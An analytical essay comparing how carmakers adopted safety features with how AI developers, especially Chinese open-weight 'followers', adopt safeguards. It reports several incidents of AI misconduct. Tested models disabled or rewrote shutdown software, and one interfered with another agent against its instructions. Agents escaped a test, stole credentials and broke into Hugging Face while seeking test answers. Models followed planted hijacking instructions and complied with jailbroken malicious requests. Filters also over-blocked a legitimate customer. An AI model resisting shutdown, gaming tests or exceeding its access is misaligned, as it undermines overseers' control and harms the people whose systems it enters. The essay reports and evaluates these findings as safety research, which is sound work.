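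Volvo Cars' *A heritage of safety innovations* credits the waiver with saving over a million lives, but that result also depended on carmakers fitting belts and people wearing them. Germany did not require belts in new cars until 1974, a decade or more after the design became free to use.

A supplier has a stronger reason to spread a safety feature, because it earns money from every carmaker that adopts it. Bosch developed stability control with Mercedes-Benz and then sold it to other carmakers, and competing suppliers offered their own systems. A carmaker that bought one received working hardware and software that it mainly had to tune to its cars, so it didn't have to repeat years of research. But unless the law required the system, the carmaker still had to decide that it was worth the price. The US requirement for new light vehicles took full effect only in 2011, 16 years after stability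 control first appeared in a Mercedes.

### Shared safety filters and research

In AI, the closest match to Bosch's product is a ready-made safety filter. In December 2023 Meta published Llama Guard, a model that flags harmful requests and answers. Google, OpenAI and Alibaba have since released similar models. A follower can put one in front of its hosted service fairly quickly, though the filter uses some computing power and wrongly blocks some requests.

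Researchers use these filters. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, for example, used a version of Llama Guard to judge whether student models had complied with harmful requests. Companies that build products on open-weight models can use the filters too, but there is less public evidence that followers run them on their own services. Free filters had been available for more than two years when UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, yet K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits.

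A general filter may not have been enough. It screens for broad kinds of harmful content, such as violence, sexual material and self-harm, but an agent developing an exploit can look much like one fixing a bug. To tell them apart, a developer needs a specialized classifier like Fable's, which runs on Anthropic's servers. Followers need this kind of filter most, but it is among the hardest to share. Besides competition, Anthropic has a security reason not to publish its classifier, because attackers with their own copy could practice on it until they found a way past it.

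Shared research has probably spread further. Public papers described the main ways of training refusals, including reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2022 and a simpler alternative, direct preference optimization, in 2023, so any developer can use them. The papers explain how to make a model refuse, but each developer decides what it should refuse. Published methods can also be used to weaken refusals. *SafeSteer* uses steering to make a model refuse more, while *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* uses it to make a model refuse less.

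Carmakers build Bosch's stability control into the car, and few owners ever remove it. A developer that publishes weights can include a filter in the download, as Stability AI did, but it can't make anyone run the filter, even one that is free and works perfectly. Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers are better placed to act as suppliers, because a single filter on their servers can cover every model they offer.

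## Which safeguards follower models have and lack

Outside testers have measured the safeguards of follower models since early 2025. At first, a common jailbreak made DeepSeek's models comply with almost any harmful request. By the summer of 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model refused most openly malicious requests and resisted well-known ways of hijacking agents. It still helped with advanced hacking when the user didn't state a malicious purpose.

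### DeepSeek's models in 2025

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on it. R1 blocked none of them, while other leading models blocked at least some, according to Fortune (2025).

In September 2025 CAISI published a larger comparison, which tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Most of the 19 benchmarks measured performance, but some measured security.

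In the hijacking test, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's planted instructions as agents running on leading US models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The ratio doesn't show how often agents were hijacked, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

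CAISI also sent the models overtly malicious requests, using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek gave detailed answers to 95–100% of requests on subjects such as phishing and malware, compared with 5–12% for the US models.

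CAISI's next assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, covered its abilities and political censorship but not its safeguards against misuse.

### MiniMax M2, an early exception

Some followers had stronger safeguards than DeepSeek. In November 2025 Holistic AI, a San Francisco company that sells tools for managing AI risks, tested each of several Chinese models with about 300 prompts, some harmful, some borderline and some harmless. *The Chinese AI Surge* (Kerravala, 2025) reports how often each model's answers were safe and how often it resisted jailbreaks.

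| Model | Safe answers | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Over 99% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | Over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | Over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Exp | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 94% | 84% |
| Qwen QwQ-32B | 87% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 | 81% | 42% |

MiniMax M2, a Chinese model, refused as well as Claude and slightly better than GPT-4.5. Results for the other Chinese models varied greatly, even between two models from Alibaba, so Chinese origin was a poor predictor of how well a model would refuse.

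A model can get a perfect score on a test this small and still fail sometimes. Even if all 300 prompts had been jailbreaks, a model that fails 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing every one (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Only some of the prompts were jailbreaks, so the true failure rate could be higher than 1%. Holistic AI also has a commercial interest in the results because it offers companies a way to add safeguards to open models. Kerravala's article recommends its product.

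DeepSeek's score depends heavily on the test. Holistic AI found that one DeepSeek model resisted 87% of jailbreaks, weeks after CAISI reported that another had complied with 94% of malicious requests. DeepSeek may have improved its newer model, but Holistic AI may also have used weaker attacks.

### GLM-5.2 in July 2026

CAISI examined GLM-5.2 in more detail, comparing it with other Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, and with closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

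In its simulated office, CAISI hid instructions for four tasks an attacker might want an agent to do. It tried 31 publicly available attacks on practice cases, then used the most effective one for each combination of model, task and hiding place. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to resist public attacks, because anyone can look them up. A harder test used an automated system that kept writing new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones. This test covered only one task and one hiding place for the attacks, so the ranking is less certain than the result for public attacks.

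CAISI then tested refusals with 30 requests for help with hacking. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose, because much hacking work also has legitimate uses. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreak often made the model's answers less detailed, and so less useful to an attacker.

GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks. Each task allowed up to 300 messages, and CAISI counted how many messages a model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it. The tasks asked for a working exploit without giving a malicious reason, so an attacker may be able to avoid a refusal by leaving out the purpose.

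GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the US models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, and some may have been useless to someone trying to make a weapon. The test is therefore a better measure of how readily a model answers than of how dangerous its answers are.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

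Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out simulated attacks.

K3 was also better at those attacks than GLM-5.2. The institutes gave it access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and told it to work through a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would probably have been harder to attack.

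The US models ran without their filters, so the assessment doesn't show how often they would have refused the same tasks with their normal safeguards on.

The institutes published their findings on July 23, four days before Moonshot planned to release K3's weights, so they probably used a hosted version. This matters for judging Moonshot, because the company could have put filters around a hosted version. But it may have given the testers special access without its usual filters, as US companies did.

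### DeepSeek's models in late 2026

In October 2026 a Chinese group, Fangcun AI, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through DeepSeek's public service. It ran 34 evaluations of whether an agent would go beyond its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including scenarios about blackmail and dangerous tools.

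When V4.1 Flash was warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. That fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. During a long task, the model also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with it. Fangcun, which took no money or special access from DeepSeek, warned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so its behavior in normal use could differ.

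A month later, the Beijing-based group Concordia AI published the results of tests DeepSeek had commissioned on a larger model. According to Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and had no say in the findings. Concordia compared the model with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that DeepSeek's model was substantially safer than its predecessor, but that its protection against deliberate attacks remained weak.

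Concordia tested V4 Pro with and without additional guardrails. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved its robustness to attacks by 18 to 47 points, and helped most with biology. With guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to stay running in 12% of cases, down from 40% without them.

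With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the test.

Unlike the refusal tests, the shutdown results show how a model behaves when its task conflicts with human control. Pioneers have not solved this problem either, so followers do not yet have a reliable safeguard to copy. In 2025, for example, the US group Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script.

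### What improved between 2025 and 2026

The improvement is clearest for hijacking and openly malicious requests. The better evidence that followers have improved comes from Fangcun and Concordia, which both found newer DeepSeek models safer than older ones. CAISI's 2025 and 2026 results can't establish a trend on their own, because the first set covered DeepSeek and the strongest results in the second came from Z.ai. In the same round of tests, CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 more robust than DeepSeek V4, so part of the apparent progress may be due to Z.ai being a more careful company.

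Concordia AI also monitors models from many developers. In May 2026 its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August the newsletter reported that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Better safeguards may not lower risk if a model's dangerous abilities grow faster.

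CAISI's results allow a rough estimate of the safeguard lag for openly malicious requests. OpenAI released GPT-5, one of the US models in the September 2025 comparison, that August. Ten months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which refused most such requests even under a jailbreak. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. By this measure, the safeguard lagged by about ten months and overall ability by about six, a difference of four months.

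The estimate could easily be wrong by several months. CAISI may have used easier requests or jailbreaks in 2026 than in 2025. Counting from the May 2025 release of Claude Opus 4, another model in the earlier comparison, would make the safeguard lag 13 months. But if MiniMax M2 was as robust as Holistic AI found, at least one follower had caught up by late 2025. The capability lag is uncertain too. In its 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4, CAISI put the usual US lead over Chinese models at roughly eight months.

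The lag for exploit development can't be calculated because neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 had a working safeguard. A refusal test would also not detect the effect of Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro's training data, because a model that is worse at hacking can still accept every request.

The results only partly fit the idea that followers first build the safeguards their own customers notice. Resistance to hijacking improved, but so did refusal of openly malicious requests, which mainly protects other people. Another possible explanation for the results is that recognizing a stated wish to cause harm is easier for a model than telling exploit development from bug fixing.

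### How fair are the comparisons?

It makes sense to check CAISI's results against other sources, because CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and was testing US companies' main competitors. The government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

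In China, Fangcun and Concordia also found serious gaps in DeepSeek's models, and Britain's institute shared responsibility for the Kimi K3 findings. CAISI has reported results that favored a Chinese company, including GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. Political pressure may affect which models CAISI tests and how officials describe the results, but there is little sign that CAISI invented the weaknesses.

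The test conditions are a bigger problem. For the GLM-5.2 comparison, CAISI ran the Chinese models without filters but left the US companies' hosted filters on. This is a fair test of what someone can do with a downloaded model, but a poor test of how carefully Z.ai protects users of its own service or whether its trained refusals are worse than Anthropic's.

In Concordia's tests, adding guardrails improved V4 Pro's robustness by 18 to 47 points. The gap between DeepSeek and the US models in CAISI's 2025 jailbreak test was 86 points. The tests used different models and attacks, so one number can't be subtracted from the other, but filters could plausibly explain much, though not all, of a gap that size. The US models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation also included gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can run without OpenAI's filters.

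To separate the effect of trained refusals from that of system-level filters, a tester would have to run each company's model both through its official service and without the filters. The unfiltered results would show how the models' trained refusals compare, and the difference between each model's filtered and unfiltered results would show how much its filters add. US companies already let CAISI switch off their filters when it measures hacking ability, so it could do the same when measuring refusals.

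Comparing "US models" with "Chinese models" also hides large differences among US models. In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four US models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be reliably jailbroken for under $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Google trailed on safeguards in this test even though it is a pioneer in capability.

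UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. It also compares two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. A pioneer's safeguards can therefore become much stronger in half a year, and a follower that matches an older version may still be behind.

Newer results covering more models support the same conclusion. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the US company Gray Swan, tests how well the safeguards of 54 models withstand jailbreaks from people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would succeed at least once about 25% of the time against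 Astra and 69% of the time against Neon. Attempts aren't independent in practice, but a small difference per attempt can still become a large one for a persistent attacker.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Such a ranking can show the risks users of each model face, but not whether publishing the weights causes the weakness, because companies that publish weights may also spend less on safety or have less experience with misuse.

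### Who publishes safety tests?

A developer may never report a model's good safeguards, or may describe poor ones at length, so company conduct has to be judged on separate evidence.

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It counted a release only if someone could match a published safety result to that specific model. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites Reuters, gives these totals:

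| Published safety information | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result for the specific model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result for the specific model, only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some disclosure, but no result for the specific model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The second and third rows follow from subtracting the published totals. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

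Under this strict rule, if a company tested one model and then released five variants, the result would count only for the model it named. The rule is reasonable because further training can change how a model refuses requests, but it makes companies that release many variants look worse.

The count also gives a small experimental model as much weight as a flagship. The nine companies released about 95 models each on average, so most of the 857 can't have been flagships. Some date from 2021, when the risks were smaller. The 1.1% figure is strong evidence that Chinese companies don't routinely publish safety results, but it doesn't show how often they publish them for their flagships. Companies may also have tested models privately, and Chinese rules require some security assessments before a public launch.

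Z.ai's silence about GLM-5.2's safeguards is more significant, because the model was its best and probably the strongest open-weight model in the world at its release. DeepSeek took a step forward by commissioning Concordia's tests. But Concordia published the results in November, more than three months after the August date in the model's name, so they would not count as available at launch under SemiAnalysis's rule.

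SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases, so its figures can't show whether Meta, xAI or Mistral do better. The closest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's "risk assessment" grade covers the tests run on a company's flagship models, including those by outside testers. The "current harms" grade combines safety benchmark results with other matters, such as privacy, watermarking and military use.

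| Company | Country | Risk assessment | Current harms | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | US | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F |

Some followers outside China also have weak safety practices. Mistral came last, below all three Chinese companies, although it is based in the European Union, which has some of the world's strictest AI laws. Meta and xAI did better than the Chinese companies on risk assessment, but Z.ai and Alibaba did better than both on current harms. This difference supports judging what a company tests separately from how its products behave.

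Experts could reasonably weigh the evidence behind these grades differently. The Future of Life Institute itself cautions that Chinese and US companies are hard to compare, because US companies make more voluntary pledges while Chinese ones respond more to laws and government standards. A company can also lose marks for publishing little, even if it does more in private.

Disclosure has not improved steadily. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that xAI and Z.ai had begun sharing more about how they assess risks. By the following summer, xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh in the institute's ranking, and Z.ai still received an F for risk assessment.

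### Specialized biology models

Tests of chatbots don't cover models trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. These models can help design new proteins or predict the effects of a mutation, and some of these abilities could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Refusal training doesn't suit most of them, because users enter a sequence without saying what it's for.

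In January 2025 Epoch AI reported that only 3% of the 375 biology models it had surveyed had any safeguards. This suggests that safeguards are not yet a normal part of releasing a biology model. The figure doesn't measure danger, since many of the models do narrow, harmless tasks and don't need safeguards.

The main exceptions are safeguards that leave data out of training. The Arc Institute, a US research organization, and its partners published the DNA model Evo 2 in February 2025. They had trained it without data from viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and it performed poorly on those viruses as a result. Anyone who downloads the weights gets this safeguard with them, but another developer gets it only by starting from Evo 2 or leaving out the same data.

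Academic groups build many of these models and publish them so that other scientists can check and extend their work. In this field the pioneer often releases its model openly and without safeguards, so the danger is present before any follower builds its own.

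## Adoption by choice: cost, buyers and who is protected

A company has a reason to add a safety feature without any pledge, rating or law if it expects to gain more than it loses. The condition, with everything measured in profit, is

added sales + avoided liability + better reputation > cost of the feature + sales lost to annoyance

Suppose a feature costs a carmaker $50 per car, and the company otherwise earns $1,000 on each of 100,000 cars. The feature has to attract just over 5,000 extra buyers to pay for itself. If it also annoys 2,000 people enough that they buy another make, it has to attract over 7,000. The company can reduce its risk by selling the feature as an option, but then many cars will go without it.

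When a company chooses whether to add a safeguard, it considers the benefit to strangers only if buyers care about that benefit, a court might make the company pay for leaving the safeguard out, or the company's reputation depends on it.

### Ford's safety package of 1956

Car executives used to say that safety doesn't sell, and their favorite evidence was Ford's campaign for its 1956 models. Ford gave every car stronger door latches, a steering wheel that absorbed some of a crash's force and a mirror less likely to scatter glass. Seat belts and padding for the dashboard and sun visors were optional. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US transport department, reports that Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to $21.8 million and set aside a third of it for safety. Making belts standard would have cost about $25 per car, or over $37.5 million a year, and Ford didn't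 know whether people wanted them.

The sales figures only partly support the legend that customers rejected the package while Chevrolet won the year with power and styling. Chevrolet did outsell Ford, which introduced new advertisements without the safety theme in March 1956. But Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5%, slightly less than the whole industry's 26.6%, and its share of new registrations rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. The share of General Motors (GM), Chevrolet's parent company, stayed at 50.8%.

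The options sold fairly well. About 45% of buyers ordered the padding. Ford announced that one in seven had ordered belts, though another count in Ronan's history gives 11.2%. Robert McNamara, the Ford vice-president behind the campaign, told Congress that the company suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to an order of 50 a month. Ford also pointed out that only 4% of buyers had ordered power steering in its first year, but power steering cost far more than the padding, which was $16.

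Ronan's figures support the claim that many people bought cheap safety options when a large company advertised them, which is narrower than his conclusion that safety sold. More than 85% of buyers still went without belts, and the market shares don't show whether the campaign brought Ford any customers. Some Ford officials credited it with 200,000 extra sales, but Ronan gives no evidence for that number.

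It's also unclear why Ford ended the campaign. Its executives blamed falling sales, but Ronan repeats the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's account that GM executives pressed Ford to stop because talk of crashes would put people off cars in general.

### General Motors' airbags

GM told the government in 1970 that it would have airbags in all its cars by 1975. According to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), it later planned to build 100,000 cars with airbags for the 1974 model year and a million for 1975. Albaum, an insurance executive and former IIHS board member, makes no claim to neutrality. GM sold about 10,000 of these cars before dropping the option after the 1976 model year. *Air Bag Update* (Smith, 1977) gives a total of about 11,000, which includes Chevrolets that GM had supplied to fleets for a trial.

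In 1975 GM said it had spent $60 million on the airbag and was losing $250 on each one it sold. Spread over 10,000 cars, the $60 million came to $6,000 per car, but it would have been $60 per car over the million cars in the original plan. Low sales therefore made the airbag look much more expensive than it might have been.

GM blamed weak demand, but its own choices had made the airbag harder to sell. It offered the option only on large cars, whose sales collapsed after the 1973 oil embargo. The price rose from about $225 to about $400 in two years, according to Ate Up With Motor's *Out in Front*. GM officials later acknowledged that they had failed to promote the airbag, according to *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, part of a 1982 background paper for Congress. Booz Allen Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983) drew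 on interviews with dealers and consumers and concluded that a seller would first have to calm buyers' fears and doubts.

GM wasn't acting purely by choice either. The 1982 paper found that carmakers repeatedly announced airbags or automatic belts when the government proposed a rule, then cut their plans when the rule was delayed or weakened.

Ford tried again in the 1980s, offering a driver's airbag on two ordinary models, the Tempo and the Topaz, for about $815. IIHS had expected around 5% of the 350,000 buyers, or 17,500, to choose it in 1986. By May 1987 Ford had sold 1,453. It then temporarily cut the price to $295. Mercedes-Benz had little trouble selling airbags to its richer customers.

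Demand for airbags grew within a few years. In March 1990, two Chryslers with airbags collided head-on in Virginia, and both drivers walked away, although only one had worn a seat belt. Chrysler used the crash in its television advertisements. In the 1990 model year, 27% of new US cars had a driver's airbag. Mannering and Winston (1995) concluded that carmakers offered airbags because buyers would pay for them, and that buyers became more willing to pay as they heard about real crashes from the media and friends.

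By then, however, a federal rule required automatic protection, which carmakers could provide with either airbags or automatic belts. Buyers' preferences help explain why carmakers chose airbags, but we can't infer from them how many cars would have had airbags without the rule.

### Safety features sold in packages

Carmakers installed most modern driver-assistance systems, such as automatic emergency braking and lane-departure warnings, before any law required them. They usually introduced these systems on the expensive versions of a model, alongside features unrelated to safety. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) uses the Acura MDX as an example. The top version got driver assistance in the 2015 model year and the middle version in 2018, but the cheapest still lacked it when the study's data ended.

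This pattern let the economists compare nearly identical cars with and without the systems, using registrations and police crash reports from Texas for 2010 to 2018. Driver assistance reduced a motorist's risk of any crash by 11–14% and of a fatal single-vehicle crash by about a third. The effect on fatal multi-vehicle crashes was small and uncertain.

The American Automobile Association found that 92.7% of new US models in 2018 offered at least one such feature, but sometimes only as an option, so many of the cars sold will have lacked it. It is also hard to tell how much buyers wanted the safety features, because someone who paid for the top version may have wanted the leather seats. Bundling can spread a feature that few people would buy separately, but wealthier buyers get it first.

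### Protecting people outside the car

Arnould and Grabowski (1981), in *Auto Safety Regulation*, examined two reasons why buyers might choose too little safety. Buyers may be badly informed, or some of the benefit may go to other people. Better information helped the adoption of airbags because they could save the buyer. It does less for the adoption of softer hoods, which protect pedestrians' heads but give the driver almost no protection.

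From 1997, the European crash-testing program Euro NCAP rated cars separately for protecting occupants and pedestrians, which allows a rough comparison. The Renault Laguna earned the first top score for occupants in 2001. No car earned the top score for pedestrians until the Citroën C6 in 2005, the year European pedestrian rules began to apply to new models. The two scales aren't equally hard, so the four-year difference is only suggestive. But most cars scored much better for protecting occupants than pedestrians, even though the same carmakers were responsible for both, with the same engineers and budgets.

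The US government did not propose a rule on hoods and pedestrians' head injuries until September 2024. Pedestrian deaths had risen from about 4,100 in 2009 to over 7,500 in 2022. Speed, road design and distraction probably contributed, but so did the vehicles. Buyers like tall vehicles, and the extra danger falls on pedestrians rather than on the buyers. IIHS found that pickups, SUVs and vans with hoods more than 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than cars with low, sloping hoods.

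Automatic braking for pedestrians has spread more easily than softer hoods. It can use much of the equipment that a car already needs to avoid hitting other cars, and most drivers want to avoid hitting people. But many early systems worked poorly in the dark, when most pedestrian deaths happen. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* reports that night performance had improved by 2025 but still varied a lot between models. Carmakers asked the US government to delay tougher ratings that cover pedestrian braking, saying they needed more time.

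### What AI safeguards cost

An AI filter uses computing power on every exchange it checks, and it annoys customers when it blocks harmless requests. The clearest public figures come from Anthropic's filters that block requests for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The first version, published in early 2025, increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of customers' requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic described a new version that added about 1% to the computing needed and refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

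The company reported these numbers itself, and most customers never ask about anything close to a chemical weapon. A filter against hacking is likely to annoy more people, because programmers are among the heaviest users of AI and much of their work on security flaws resembles an attack. Anthropic knowingly blocked many harmless requests when it launched Fable 5, and it's hard to see how it could have avoided this without letting more dangerous requests through.

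Testing takes skilled labor. Before Anthropic published its first version, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours trying to break a prototype, about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Developers also need staff to review suspicious accounts and repair filters when someone gets around them, but they rarely publish what this work costs.

A follower with fewer customers has to recover these fixed costs from less revenue, which was GM's problem with its $60 million airbag. Trained refusals add little to the cost of running a model, but they can drive users away. A developer that releases its weights also gets less from its spending on filters, because they protect only its own hosted service.

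### Which safeguards followers have reason to build

The adoption condition implies that followers will build resistance to agent hijacking before strong refusals on biology or hacking, because hijacking resistance can win business customers, while strong refusals can drive customers away.

GLM-5.2 fits this prediction only in part, because it refuses most openly malicious requests, which does little for the paying customer. Reputation may explain the refusals. Any journalist can show that a chatbot wrote a phishing email on request, but it takes an expert to show that a model can help build a serious exploit. DeepSeek's models fit the prediction less well. Their agents were easy to hijack in 2025, perhaps because few businesses yet trusted agents with anything important.

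Technical difficulty explains the results on hacking about as well as demand does, because developing an exploit looks so much like fixing a bug. Difficulty explains less in biology, because Anthropic has published its method and its filters now make few mistakes. A follower would still need experts to decide which questions are dangerous.

Governments have also pushed developers in different directions. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to block Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak in Fable's cyber safeguards. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could show that its cyber safeguards were robust. American pioneers therefore had a strong reason to build these safeguards even if customers disliked them. Chinese developers face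 rules that put more weight on prohibited content, including political content.

Resistance to hijacking could also be a by-product of training better agents. To finish its user's task, an agent has to ignore distractions, and an attacker's instruction in an email is one kind of distraction. If this is the main cause, resistance should improve with general skill as an agent, whoever the customers are. If demand matters more, models from companies that sell mainly to businesses should resist hijacking better than equally skilled models from competitors. Too few developers' models have been through the same tests to show which matters more.

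Customer demand is a good explanation for the work on hijacking but a poor one for the refusals, where reputation and government pressure probably matter more.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-known case of a safeguard blocking a legitimate customer involves Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents entered the company's systems in July 2026 after escaping from a test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads and ran code on one of the company's machines. The agents then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no sign that they had altered its public models.

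According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the agents were trying to find the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) later said that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, would assess how its models had behaved.

Hugging Face's staff needed to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first sent it to leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. The stolen credentials in the log also never left the company.

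People quickly used the case in a larger argument. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue." Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who has a business interest in open models, said that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. In *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, Wei (2026), a former correspondent for Chinese state television, presented GLM-5.2 as an American company's unlikely rescuer.

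That headline overstates what happened. Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring system had already detected the intrusion when the team began analyzing the log. GLM-5.2 helped the staff understand what had happened, and they closed the flaws and rebuilt the affected machines. The company did not name the models that failed, so outsiders cannot repeat the requests. It also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

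The safeguards did have a real drawback in this case, since they sent Hugging Face, a legitimate customer with urgent work, to a competitor. But reading an attacker's log is much less dangerous than writing a new exploit, and a better filter might allow the first while blocking the second. Sacks also overlooks that GLM-5.2 was much worse at hacking than the strongest US models. Removing the US models' safeguards would have given attackers abilities they couldn't get from the Chinese model.

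One response is to offer defenders vetted access, in which the developer checks customers' identity and purpose and then applies fewer restrictions to them. Anthropic offers this through Mythos, and OpenAI has run a program called Trusted Access for Cyber since February 2026. Vetting matters for the adoption condition because it reduces the sales developers lose when safeguards annoy customers, while keeping the safeguard in place for everyone else.

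A company has to apply for vetted access before it needs it, since an attack over a weekend leaves no time to apply. Hugging Face did not say whether it had applied anywhere. Small companies may never apply, and a developer may turn down applicants it can't easily check, such as independent researchers abroad. Vetting also doesn't solve the privacy problem, because the customer still has to send its stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face advises having a capable model ready on one's own machines. Vetted access seems a good option for large organizations that plan ahead, but some defenders will still want an open model.

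### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits gave carmakers another reason to protect the people inside their cars. Roger Maugh, Ford's safety director in the 1980s, told Albaum that the company expected endless litigation unless its customers were restrained in a crash. *The Road to Optimal Safety* (Fodouop, 2023) cites an earlier article arguing that product liability forced carmakers to improve safety in the 1970s. Fodouop doubts that liability will work as well for automated driving, because outsiders struggle to find out why the software made a decision. By 2023, most of the few lawsuits over automated-driving crashes had been settled or dismissed, or were still pending.

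Insurers can pay buyers directly for choosing safety features. In 1988 the US insurer USAA offered customers $300 for buying an optional airbag, along with a 60% discount on part of their injury cover. Insurance can also reward drivers for protecting others, if insurers pass on the savings from fewer claims. HLDI found that cars with automatic emergency braking had 13% fewer property damage claims, which in the United States cover damage the driver does to other people's property.

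In AI, insurance is more likely to encourage safeguards that protect the user than ones that protect strangers, because a criminal who uses a model to attack strangers won't buy insurance. A business may want cover in case someone hijacks its agent, and an insurer can ask for tests before selling a policy. In late 2025, however, several US insurers, including W. R. Berkley, asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from some business policies.

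Liability could reach further, because the European Union's new product liability law treats software as a product. The law applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts will have to decide whether this exemption covers a company that gives away its model weights to attract customers to a paid service.

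Before suing anyone, a victim has to know which model the attacker used. Hugging Face had the complete log but still didn't know when it published its account. OpenAI could identify its own models because it had been running them. If the attacker had downloaded an open-weight model, the model's developer would have had no record of the attack.

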